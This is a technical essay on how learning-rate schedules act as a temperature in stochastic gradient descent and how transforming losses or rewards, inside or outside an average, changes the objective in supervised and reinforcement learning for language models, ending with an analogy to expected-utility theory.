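*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for general non-convex losses, the long-run distribution of SGD resembles a Gibbs distribution whose temperature is the step size. Its energy levels depend on both the loss and the statistics of the noise, so the region SGD visits most need not contain the global minimum. Although the simple formula e^(−L/T) does not hold here, the time SGD spends around different minima still depends exponentially on numerical differences in energy, which the order of the losses does not determine.

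### The learning rate is also a temperature

If the step size acts as a temperature, a learning-rate schedule changes the temperature as well as rescaling training time. Suppose L = x²/2 and each gradient contains independent noise with variance 1. After many steps at a fixed learning rate η, the expected loss levels off at η/(4 − 2η), or roughly η/4 when η is small.

A run of 100 steps at η = 0.1 and a run of 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 have the same learning-rate sum, 10. Under gradient flow, both would end at the same point, almost exactly at the minimum. With noise, the expected loss is 0.026 for the first run and 0.0025 for the second. Each step adds noise with variance η² to x. Increasing the learning-rate sum by 1 takes 10 steps in the first run, which add a total variance of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and 100 steps in the second, which add 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

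Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the general version in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*. They measure time by the sum of the learning rates, which they call intrinsic time. The learning-rate schedule then has no effect on the downhill part of the motion and affects only the noise, whose variance is proportional to the current learning rate divided by the batch size.

Transforming the loss has the same side effect, because the multiplier f′(L), computed from the total loss, scales the noise in the batch gradient along with the gradient itself. Unless engineers correct the learning rate for it, a transformation changes both how fast training proceeds and how strongly noise affects it. Experiments on learning-rate schedules therefore also show how much a transformation could matter in practice.

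### Runs with equal learning-rate sums

Engineers usually raise the learning rate during a short warmup and lower it later. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually after the warmup, following part of a cosine curve. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps it constant for most of training and lowers it only near the end. If schedules only rescaled training time, two runs with equal learning-rate sums would finish with the same loss.

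Researchers at OpenAI reported something close to this in 2020. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) recounts their finding that the choice of schedule had little effect on a language model's final loss, provided that the sum of the learning rates was large enough and the schedule had both a warmup and a final decay to nearly zero. The need for a warmup and a decay suggests that the sum alone does not determine the final loss.

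Tissue and colleagues proposed a formula that includes the decay:

L = L₀ + A·S^(−α) − C·D

S is the sum of the learning rates. D, the annealing area, grows whenever the learning rate falls. Each cut adds to D gradually over roughly the next 1,000 steps, for a total of about 1,000 times the size of the cut. This delay reflects the observation that the loss responds some steps after the learning rate changes direction.

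They fitted the formula to a model with 594 million parameters, using one constant and one cosine run of 20,000 steps:

L = 2.628 + 0.429 S^(−0.550) − 0.411 D

It then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with other schedules, with a mean error of about 0.2 per cent.

The fitted formula predicts different losses for two schedules with the same summed learning rate, S. With a peak learning rate of 0.0002, a constant-rate run reaches S = 4 after 20,000 steps, and a cosine run that decays to zero reaches it after 40,000. The predicted loss is 2.83 for the constant-rate run and 2.75 for the cosine run, a gap of 0.08 nats, which makes the cosine run's perplexity about 8 per cent lower. The constant-rate run would need about 52,000 steps to reach 2.75.

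Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, build their method on the idea of using the sum of learning rates as a clock. They match each step of a run with a falling learning rate to the point where a constant-rate run has the same sum, then compare the two losses. The losses are similar, but the gap is too large to neglect. Most of their experiments use models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and a further test uses a model with about 1 billion. Each step uses fresh text, so training loss and test loss stay close.

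In one experiment, the learning rate stays at 0.0003 for 8,000 steps and then drops to 0.00009. The next 3,000 steps add as much to the summed learning rate as 900 steps at the higher rate, so step 11,000 of this run is compared with step 8,900 of a run that stays at 0.0003. The gap in loss between the two runs is zero at the drop, rises to around 0.09, and then levels off. Chance cannot explain a gap of that size, because the final losses of a 25-million-parameter model trained with three different random seeds had a standard deviation of only about 0.001.

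Their multi-power law describes the gap:

L(t) = L₀ + A·S(t)^(−α) − B Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) G(ηₖ^(−γ) Sₖ(t))

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−β)

S(t) is the learning-rate sum up to step t, including the warmup, and Sₖ(t) is the part accumulated since step k. The first two terms depend only on S(t). In the loss-reduction term, each cut in the learning rate eventually lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the cut. This reduction is gradual because G rises from 0 towards 1 as training continues after the cut.

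They also tried simpler formulas on the 25-million-parameter model. The table shows how well each one predicts the loss curves, measured by R², the share of the variation that the formula accounts for.

| Formula | R² | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate sum only | 0.831 | 0.038 |
| Sum, plus a term proportional to the total fall in learning rate | 0.980 | 0.0077 |
| Annealing law of Tissue and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.0047 |
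| Multi-power law | 0.9975 | 0.0039 |

Accounting for how far the learning rate has fallen removes about four fifths of the error that remains when only the sum is used. But the simple formula in the second row leaves out the delay, and taken literally it leads to an absurd schedule that keeps the learning rate at its peak until the last step, then drops it to zero. The full law gives a schedule with a long stable phase followed by a decay. Luo and colleagues trained models on schedules derived from the full law and got final losses more than 0.02 lower than with cosine schedules.

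### Signal and noise

The multi-power law is a fit to data, apart from a derivation for quadratic losses under special assumptions. Li and colleagues derive a similar law for kernel regression, in which a model learns a weighted sum of fixed features by reducing its squared error. They assume that the strengths of the features and the target's dependence on them both follow power laws. Their functional scaling law gives the expected loss at intrinsic time t, after subtracting the part due to random errors in the labels. Up to constant factors, it is

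(limit set by model size) + e(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t − z) [e(z) + σ²] γ(z) dz

The signal term, e(t) = (1 + t)^(−s), is the loss that would remain at time t if training had no noise. It depends only on the learning-rate sum, so for this term the schedule only sets how fast training time passes. The exponent s is smaller for harder tasks.

The integral is the noise term. At time z, training injects noise in proportion to γ(z), the learning rate divided by the batch size. The bracket gives the strength of the gradient noise, which comes partly from the remaining error and partly from label noise with variance σ². The forgetting kernel, K(t) = (1 + t)^(−(2 − 1/q)), describes how later training erases the injected noise. The exponent q measures how quickly the features weaken. With q = 4, noise injected 9 units of intrinsic time ago has about 2 per cent of the weight of fresh noise. A high learning rate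 early in training therefore does little lasting harm, because there is time to forget the noise, but noise injected at the end has no time to decay.

For s = 0.5 and q = 4, a case they also simulate, 100 times as much data reduces the reducible loss by a factor of about 4.6 with the best constant learning rate, and by a factor of 10 with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. These factors apply in the limit of large datasets, with constant label noise and a model large enough not to be the bottleneck.

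The formula also works for language models, although the proof does not cover them. Li and colleagues trained models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. When fitted to a run whose learning rate fell in two sudden steps, the formula accurately predicted the loss curves for cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules. They also show that integration by parts gives their formula nearly the same form as the multi-power law.

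*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the law to derive the best schedule for a given number of steps. Fixing the sum of the learning rates also fixes the signal term, so only the noise term is left to minimise. The best learning rate at each intrinsic time is proportional to 1/√K, where K is evaluated at the intrinsic time remaining. In terms of steps, this learning rate falls as (1 − z/N)^(2q − 1), where z is the current step and N is the total number of steps.

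Task difficulty determines when the learning rate should start to decay. On easy tasks, with s above 1 − 1/q, the decay should start immediately. On hard tasks, reducing the signal term requires the largest possible sum of learning rates, so the learning rate should stay at its highest stable value and fall only near the end. With this schedule, the loss on hard tasks falls at the same rate in N as the signal term alone, and noise changes only the constant factor.

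Their neural-network experiments are consistent with this. On photographs in 100 categories, decaying over the last 40 per cent of the steps after warmup gave the best accuracy of the five durations they tried. Decaying from the end of warmup was best when the task was only to separate animals from everything else in the same photographs. For language models, the schedules that Luo and colleagues found numerically decay roughly as the remaining fraction of the decay phase to the power 1.5, which matches the theoretical shape with q = 1.25.

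### One correction for many schedules

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, reach a simpler correction by measuring the noise directly. Their analysis of a quadratic loss says that, late in training, the expected loss is approximately

(noiseless loss at the same learning-rate sum) + ¼ η × (total variance of the gradient noise)

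In the one-parameter example above, where the variance is 1, this gives the same floor of η/4.

To test it, they trained transformers with roughly 10 to 80 million parameters to predict sequences that encode small images. They took the loss curve of a run with a constant learning rate, matched other runs to it at equal sums of learning rates, and corrected for the difference in current learning rate multiplied by the measured noise. A single coefficient of 0.21 for this correction, not far from the theoretical ¼, fitted the curves well across schedules, model sizes and lengths of training. The correction omits the schedule's effect on the noise itself, which they found to be typically 3 to 10 times smaller than the effect they kept.

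They also compared models of different sizes, each trained for close to the optimal length for its compute budget. They subtracted the estimated irreducible loss, which no amount of training or model size would remove, from each loss curve and divided the rest by its final value. The curves then almost coincided when plotted against the fraction of training completed. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves of different models differed less over much of training than the losses of a single model trained with different random seeds.

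An affine transformation of each model's loss aligns the curves, but they no longer matched when the value subtracted was far from the irreducible loss. Each schedule has its own common curve. According to the analysis, converting one curve to another requires changing how training time is measured and multiplying by a factor that depends on the two learning rates.

### How much of a schedule is only a clock

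Over a whole language-model run, the learning-rate sum accounts for nearly all of the fall in loss. The loss may fall from about 10.8 nats to below 3, while the measured gaps between runs with equal learning-rate sums are around 0.1 nats or less. Late in training, however, 0.1 nats is a large difference. In the fit by Tissue and colleagues, the constant-rate run had to train 2.6 times as long to close a gap of 0.08 nats. Predicting the loss to within 0.01 nats requires both the learning-rate sum and a record of recent changes in the learning rate.

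Most of this evidence concerns losses. Two runs can have equal losses but very different parameters, so we can't conclude from matching losses that the runs followed the same path. Even two runs with the same schedule follow different paths if their batches differ. In noisy training, the clock can predict only the average loss curve, and only with a correction for temperature.

The same reasoning applies to training on perplexity. With plain SGD and a fixed learning rate, the gradient multiplier e^L, computed from the total loss L, shrinks as the loss falls and so acts like learning-rate decay. The run should therefore end with slightly lower cross-entropy than a constant-rate run on cross-entropy with the same sum of effective learning rates. The language-model experiments used variants of Adam, which cancel most of such a multiplier, so the results indicate the direction of this effect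 for plain SGD but not its size.

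## Transforming part of a sum changes the objective

In the results so far, f acts on the total loss, after the averaging. Engineers often apply a function earlier, to each example's loss, and average afterwards. The two versions have different gradients:

f((ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ)/n) has gradient f′(L) × (∇ℓ₁ + … + ∇ℓₙ)/n

(f(ℓ₁) + … + f(ℓₙ))/n has gradient (f′(ℓ₁)∇ℓ₁ + … + f′(ℓₙ)∇ℓₙ)/n

Applying f to the average loss scales the whole gradient by one multiplier. If f is instead applied to each example's loss before averaging, each example's gradient gets its own multiplier, so the total gradient can change direction, which no change of learning rate can correct. Only an affine f gives every example the same multiplier whatever the losses are.

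The inner version can also reverse the ranking of models. Suppose model A answers one prompt correctly 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time, while model B manages 40 per cent on both. A wins on the mean success rate, 0.5 to 0.4. B wins on the mean logarithm, −0.92 to −1.20. The logarithm is an increasing function, and on either prompt alone it ranks the models as the success rates do. Taking the logarithm of the mean keeps A ahead, at −0.69 to −0.92. (Utility theory makes the same distinction between transforming a gamble's expected utility and transforming the utility of each outcome.)

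There is one important exception. If each per-example loss can only be 0 or 1, the average of f(ℓ) is

f(0) + E × (f(1) − f(0))

where E is the share of errors. This is an affine function of E, so any f with f(1) above f(0) leaves the ranking alone. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows that many more elaborate ways of summarising right-or-wrong losses also reduce to the error rate. The argument does not extend to losses with many possible values, such as cross-entropy, or to a model's probability of success on each prompt.

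### Perplexity one batch at a time

A team that trains on perplexity could accidentally put f inside the average by computing the perplexity of each batch and following that gradient. A batch with a loss of 2 nats would get a gradient weight of e², about 7.4, and a batch with a loss of 4 nats would get e⁴, about 55, or 88 per cent of their combined weight. If these two batches were the whole dataset, the true perplexity e^L would weight both equally, by e³, or about 20.

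With small steps, such a run minimises the average of the batch perplexities. A setting with batch losses of 2 and 4 has a mean loss of 3 and an average batch perplexity of 31. A setting with a loss of 3.2 on both batches has a higher mean loss but a lower average batch perplexity of 24.5.

Statisticians know a close relative of this objective. The tilted risk, one of the criteria that Holland studies, is

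(1/γ) ln(average of e^(γℓ))

and a positive γ emphasises the worst losses. With γ = 1 and batches in place of examples, it is the logarithm of the average batch perplexity. That logarithm acts outside the average, so gradient flow follows the same path with or without it.

The effect is smaller when batches are large, because their losses are closer together. If two batches' losses differ by 0.1 nats, their weights differ by 11 per cent. With one token per batch, e^ℓ is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so the run minimises the average of 1/p. To train on the true perplexity, the team would have to calculate the multiplier from an estimate of the total loss and use it for every batch.

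### What right-or-wrong rewards make a model climb

When reinforcement learning is used to improve language models at mathematics and programming, the model often answers each prompt several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The update then makes the right answers more probable. Methods differ mainly in the weight they give each answer, known as its advantage. Their designers usually justify these weights as a way to reduce noise, but *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that the weights also determine the objective.

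Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Davis and Recht show that several popular methods climb

average over prompts of h(p)

for some increasing function h. By the chain rule, the gradient is the average of h′(p)∇p, so h′(p) is the weight of a prompt whose success rate is p.

The simplest method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It weights each sampled answer y by its reward R, which is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The update for that answer is R∇ln π(y), where π(y) is the model's probability of giving it. Since ∇ln π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), and averaging over the model's own answers multiplies each term by π(y), the division cancels and leaves the sum of ∇π(y) over the right answers. That sum is ∇p, so h(p) = p for REINFORCE.

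Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages ∇ln π over the right ones. If it keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of right answers, the expected value of that average is exactly ∇p/p, the gradient of ln p. If it draws only M answers and skips the prompt when all are wrong, the weight on ∇p is (1 − (1 − p)^M)/p instead of 1/p, and h is close to ln p.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method from 2024, compares each answer with the others in its group. Its objective follows in five steps:

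1. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant ε.
2. With many answers per prompt and a negligible ε, the mean approaches p. The standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)), the value for a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.
3. The expected update is therefore the average of (R − p)∇ln π, divided by √(p(1 − p)).
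4. Subtracting p does not change this average, because the average of ∇ln π is the sum of ∇π over all answers. Probabilities always add up to 1, so that sum is zero. The average of R∇ln π is ∇p, as for REINFORCE.
5. The expected update is thus ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), so h′(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function with this slope is h(p) = 2 arcsin √p.

For small groups the exact h is more complicated, and a large ε brings it closer to h(p) = p. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) derive the same arcsine in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. They note that statisticians use this function to make the variance of an observed proportion nearly independent of the true proportion, but they leave open whether that helps GRPO. Their result assumes the method uses each group of answers for a single update. It also leaves out two common additions, a limit on how far one update can move the model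 and a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The table compares the weights and applies each objective to the two models from the start of this section. The last row is a variant that Davis and Recht mention, in which GRPO divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation.

| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.1 relative to p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 relative to p = 0.5 | Average h for model A (0.9 and 0.1) | Average h for model B (0.4 and 0.4) |
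|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rejection sampling | ln p | 5 | 0.56 | −1.20 | −0.92 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 1.37 |
| GRPO with variance | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 2.78 | 2.78 | 0 | −0.41 |

Only the logarithm puts model B ahead. GRPO raises the weight of hard and easy prompts equally.

These weights multiply ∇p, which is small when success is rare. Suppose a single adjustable score s sets the success rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Then dp/ds is p(1 − p), and the gradient with respect to s is p(1 − p) under REINFORCE, √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO and 1 − p under the logarithm. For a prompt that the model solves once in a thousand tries, these are about 0.001, 0.03 and 1, so REINFORCE barely changes s, while the logarithm's gradient is close to its upper limit.

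### When h does not change the optimum

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to h(p) = p, and they give two cases in which the choice does not affect the best possible model. With a single prompt, there is nothing to average, so h acts on the whole objective and gradient flow follows the same path for every h with positive slope. If the model is expressive enough to solve every prompt with certainty, the average of any increasing h is largest when p = 1 on every prompt. They compare choosing h to choosing between the logistic and hinge losses, two standard classifier losses that lead to the same boundary when the data are separable. They accept that h may affect how training proceeds, and say its practical effect with many prompts is hard to guess.

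Between these limits the optimum can change. Suppose a model cannot tell two kinds of question apart. The right answer is "yes" for 60 per cent of the questions and "no" for the rest, and the model says "yes" with probability q. Its average success rate, 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), is highest at q = 1. GRPO's objective is also highest there, because arcsin √q and arcsin √(1 − q) add up to π/2. Raising q therefore increases the first term by as much as it decreases the second, and the first has more weight. But the average logarithm of the success rate is highest at q = 0.6. These optima do not depend on step size or gradient noise. REINFORCE and GRPO therefore lead to a model that always says "yes" and is right 60 per cent of the time, while training on the logarithm leads to one that is right only 52 per cent of the time but has some chance of getting each question right.

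Large models can solve many prompts but rarely all of them, and they share parameters between prompts, so they are closer to this example than to either limit.

### Choosing h on purpose

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for h(p) = ln p. Supervised learning maximises the logarithm of the probability of the right output, and they regard ordinary reinforcement learning as a workaround for cases where nobody can differentiate through the sampling of answers. Their case rests on the expansion

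ln p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent answers are all wrong. One minus that is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Therefore

∇ln p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. Averaging over the correct answers among M samples keeps the first M terms, so drawing more samples changes the objective and also reduces the noise.

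Tajwar and colleagues trained a small model to solve mazes. Their method, using 4 attempts per maze during training, beat RLOO, a less noisy version of REINFORCE, using 128 attempts. They also trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The models' accuracy on a single try was similar to or better than that of models trained with GRPO. When a perfect checker picked out right answers, they needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to do equally well.

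Davis and Recht object that the logarithm is a true likelihood only when each prompt has a single correct answer. The measured gains do not depend on that interpretation and have a simpler explanation. Tajwar and colleagues found that during training their models produced at least one right answer on a larger share of the prompts, and a model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers are wrong.

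*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) treats the logarithm as one member of a family that weights each prompt by p^(−γ), where p is the prompt's success rate. REINFORCE has γ = 0, the logarithm has γ = 1, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. Changing γ also changes the length of the update, so at a fixed learning rate one value can look better only because its updates are larger. Zheng therefore compares updates of equal length. The best γ then depends on the measure of success, on how strongly each prompt's success rate responds to training, and on noise, which grows when a few lucky answers get large weights. If the measure is the average success rate, γ = 0 always gives the best single small step without noise, because it follows the direction of steepest ascent. Any advantage of the logarithm on that measure must come from its effect on later steps.

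Training directly on pass@k gives a prompt with pass@1 equal to p the weight k(1 − p)^(k − 1). For k = 8, a prompt with p = 0.1 counts 61 times as much as one with p = 0.5. On any single prompt, pass@8 is an increasing function of pass@1, so the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients point the same way. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradients averaged over prompts can still conflict if learning the hard prompts makes the model worse at the others.

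Training a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on pass@8 for 500 steps, in five independent runs, raised pass@8 on problems outside the training set from 83.8 to 85.5 per cent but lowered pass@1 from 70.1 to 67.7 per cent. The cosine between the averaged gradients of pass@1 and pass@8 fell from 0.03 at the start to −0.25 at the end. A transformation applied after averaging would have kept this cosine at exactly 1.

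*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithm to tasks with continuous rewards by treating every reward threshold as a separate right-or-wrong test. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. The paper's objective averages the logarithm of that probability instead, so rare high rewards count for more.

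In one experiment, a model rewrote slow C++ programs. The reward was the speed-up if the rewrite was correct and 0 otherwise, so copying the original was a safe way to get a reward of 1. Models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, and even the best of 1,024 attempts ran on average at 0.98 times the original speed with GRPO and 0.96 times with RLOO. With the logarithmic objective, the best attempt was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, although a single attempt was less likely to be correct.

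### The same choice in supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the data supply the right token and p is the probability the model gives it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, study per-token losses of the form

(1 − p^α)/α

This approaches −ln p, the usual cross-entropy, as α approaches 0, and equals 1 − p when α = 1. The gradient with respect to the correct token's score has magnitude p^α(1 − p), so with α = 1, a token the model considers very improbable has almost no influence on training. That helps if such tokens are mostly errors in the data, but hurts if the model needs to learn them.

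Their own method, DEFT, chooses α for each token using the sum of the squares of the model's predicted probabilities. This sum is near 1 when the model is confident and near 0 when it is not. The table shows some of their results.

| Task and model | −ln p | 1 − p | DEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (average accuracy, %) | 23.5 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B (average accuracy, %) | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.0 |
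| Character-art puzzles, LLaMA-3.2-3B (similarity to the right answer, %) | 40.4 | 7.7 | 60.2 |

The mathematics model was already strong in its subject, and training it with 1 − p worked far better than cross-entropy. On the unfamiliar puzzles, 1 − p was far worse than cross-entropy, though neither improved on the untrained model's 41.9. So the better transformation depends on how strong the model is in the subject before training.

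DEFT does more than choose a transformation. It treats α as a constant when computing the gradient, but α can differ between two predictions that give the right token the same probability. The multiplier therefore varies along a level set of the token's loss, so by the converse result, the update is not the gradient of any loss.

### Adding up several scores

Developers also train language models on scores from reward models, which are networks trained on people's comparisons of answers. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer the first of two answers to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

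Transforming these scores matters even with a single reward model and a single prompt, because training usually maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(u/γ), where u is the score and γ is the strength of the penalty. As in the Gibbs distribution, γ acts as the temperature, and the difference between two answers' scores determines how much their relative odds change.

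Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose replacing the score r with ln σ(r − r₀), where r₀ is the score of a reference answer that is good enough. The new score is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99 per cent of the time and a second answer 99.9 per cent. With γ = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by about 1.01, which better fits how little the answers differ.

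When developers want answers to be both helpful and harmless, they often add a score for each quality. An answer that beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both qualities has the same raw total as one that beats it 45 per cent of the time on the first and 99 per cent on the second. If people judge the two qualities independently, the sum of the transformed scores is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good on both, which is 1.8 times as high for the balanced answer. In experiments, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that using the transformed sum improved the combination of helpfulness and harmlessness at every penalty strength they tried. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach with a function from economics, on the grounds that a plain sum lets several slightly good scores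 offset one that is dangerously low.

Even affine transformations change the objective if they differ between terms. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them, whereas GRPO normalises the sum. Suppose two answers to a prompt are scored on two criteria, and the first answer meets neither. GRPO gives the second answer the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both, while separate normalisation gives it twice the advantage for meeting both as for meeting one.

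Dividing a reward by its standard deviation changes its weight in the sum. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that when the statistics are computed over the whole batch, a reward with chosen weight w and standard deviation σ has an effective weight of w/σ. If two rewards have the same chosen weight, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 has five times the effective weight of one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

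Their own method also removes the correlations between rewards before adding them, which can turn a positive weight into a negative one. With chosen weights of 1 and 0.3, the lighter reward's weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment, the rewards for correct answers and correct formatting had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. The formatting reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13, although its chosen weight was positive.

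### Penalties

Many training objectives add a penalty R to the loss, for instance to discourage large parameter values. If f applies to the loss but not to the penalty, the gradient is

f′(L)∇L + λ∇R = f′(L) × [∇L + (λ/f′(L))∇R]

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The factor in front affects only the speed. At each moment, training therefore moves in the same direction as it would on L with a penalty weight of λ/f′(L). For perplexity this weight is λ/20 at a loss of 3 nats and λ/7.4 at a loss of 2, so the penalty becomes 2.7 times as strong relative to the loss while the loss falls by 1 nat. Applying f to the whole sum L + λR avoids the problem, because the transformation is then outside again.

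The endpoint can move too. Suppose L = (x − 2)²/2, R = x²/2 and λ = 1. Then L + R has its minimum at x = 1, while e^L + R has its minimum at about x = 1.17. Raising λ to e^0.5, about 1.65, moves the second minimum back to x = 1. In general, any endpoint of f(L) + λR is a critical point of L plus a penalty with the rescaled weight, though not always a minimum. Engineers who tune λ by trial and error may therefore reach the same model with either version of the loss, even if training takes a different path.

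A penalty that depends only on the quantity under training can merge with f. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning. Some developers multiply GRPO's updates by the failure rate 1 − p to shift effort towards hard prompts, which amounts to training on arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is largest at p = 0.5 and so favours keeping some wrong answers, but the sum still increases with p, so it is another choice of h.

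### Two players with separate clocks

In some forms of training, two models have different losses. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Transforming one model's loss speeds up or slows down only that model's training, so no single rescaling of training time can undo the effect.

Suppose the first player adjusts x to make xy small while the second adjusts y to make it large. If both follow gradient flow, the point (x, y) circles the origin. Doubling the first player's loss turns the circle into an ellipse, whereas doubling a single model's loss changes only the speed. Rescaling one player's loss can also change whether training converges. If the first player minimises 2xy − x²/2 over x and the second minimises y² − 2xy over y, the point spirals into the origin. Tripling the first player's loss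 makes the point spiral outwards.

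## How the comparison with expected utility works

Gradient flow follows the same path when the total loss is transformed by any increasing function with positive slope. Utility in the theory of choice under risk allows only affine transformations. The rules differ because the first applies to the total loss, which is an average over examples and so corresponds to the value of a whole gamble, while the affine rule applies to the utility of a single outcome.

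### Utility without risk

A person who chooses between baskets of fruit, knowing what each contains, reveals only an order of preference. Economists draw this order as indifference curves, each joining baskets that the person likes equally. These curves are the level sets of any utility function that represents the order.

Suppose a person's utility from x apples and y pears is u = xy. At 2 apples and 3 pears, the slope of u is 3 in the apple direction and 2 in the pear direction, so the person would trade pears for apples at a rate of 1.5 to 1. For ln u the slopes are 1/2 and 1/3, and their ratio is again 1.5. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution. Transforming the utility function leaves it unchanged because the chain rule multiplies both slopes by the same number, which is also why the gradient keeps its direction.

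Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes a comparison between utility and temperature that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made in the 1940s. When people knew only that one body was warmer than another, any increasing relabelling of temperatures was equally good. Thermometry then narrowed the choice to affine relabellings. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that mixing outcomes with probabilities could narrow the choice for utility in the same way.

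### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns a person whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
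- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A (and otherwise C) is better than the same chance of B (and otherwise C), whatever C is.

The theorem is that such a person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some number u attached to each outcome. To construct u, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Continuity implies that every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The outcome's utility u is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence allows us to replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent, which leaves a simple lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in this simple lottery is the expected value of u. The person prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, and therefore prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

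*Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950) uses this result to define utility as the quantity whose expectation a rational person maximises. The expectation is therefore part of what "utility" means here.

### One indifference fixes one ratio

Take someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water. Suppose this person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of tea and a 20 per cent chance of water. Any u whose expectation represents these preferences must satisfy

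u(coffee) = 0.8 u(tea) + 0.2 u(water)

Rearranging gives two differences:

u(coffee) − u(water) = 0.8 × [u(tea) − u(water)]

u(tea) − u(coffee) = 0.2 × [u(tea) − u(water)]

The improvement from water to coffee is therefore four times the improvement from coffee to tea. Scores of 10, 8 and 0 for tea, coffee and water have this ratio, and so do 25, 23 and 15. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give the right order but would imply that the person is indifferent at a 50 per cent chance of tea.

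Now let v be another function whose expectation represents the same preferences. We can choose numbers a and b so that v equals au + b for both tea and water, and a is positive because both functions are higher for tea than for water. Under both functions, the value of coffee is 80 per cent of the way from that of water to that of tea, so v equals au + b for coffee too. The same argument works for every outcome between water and tea, using that outcome's own indifference probability. If the person prefers lemonade to tea, tea becomes the middle outcome, and the lottery between lemonade and water that is exactly as good as tea fixes the value of lemonade relative to the other two. The utility of outcomes is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation.

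### The value of a lottery is only ordinal

Let U be the expected utility of a lottery. The preferences are a ranking of lotteries, and e^U or U³ gives the same ranking as U. The table compares coffee for certain with a 75 per cent chance of tea, using utilities of 1 for tea, 0.8 for coffee and 0 for water.

| Measure | Coffee for certain | 75% tea, 25% water |
|---|---|---|
| U, the expected utility | 0.80 | 0.75 |
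| e^U, transformed after averaging | 2.23 | 2.12 |
| Average of e^u, transformed before averaging | 2.23 | 2.29 |

Transforming U preserves the preference for coffee, but transforming u before averaging reverses it. In Greaves's terms, a function on lotteries "represents" a preference if better lotteries have higher values, and a function on outcomes "expectationally represents" a preference if its expected value represents the preference. U and e^U both represent the preference here, but only u and its affine transformations expectationally represent it.

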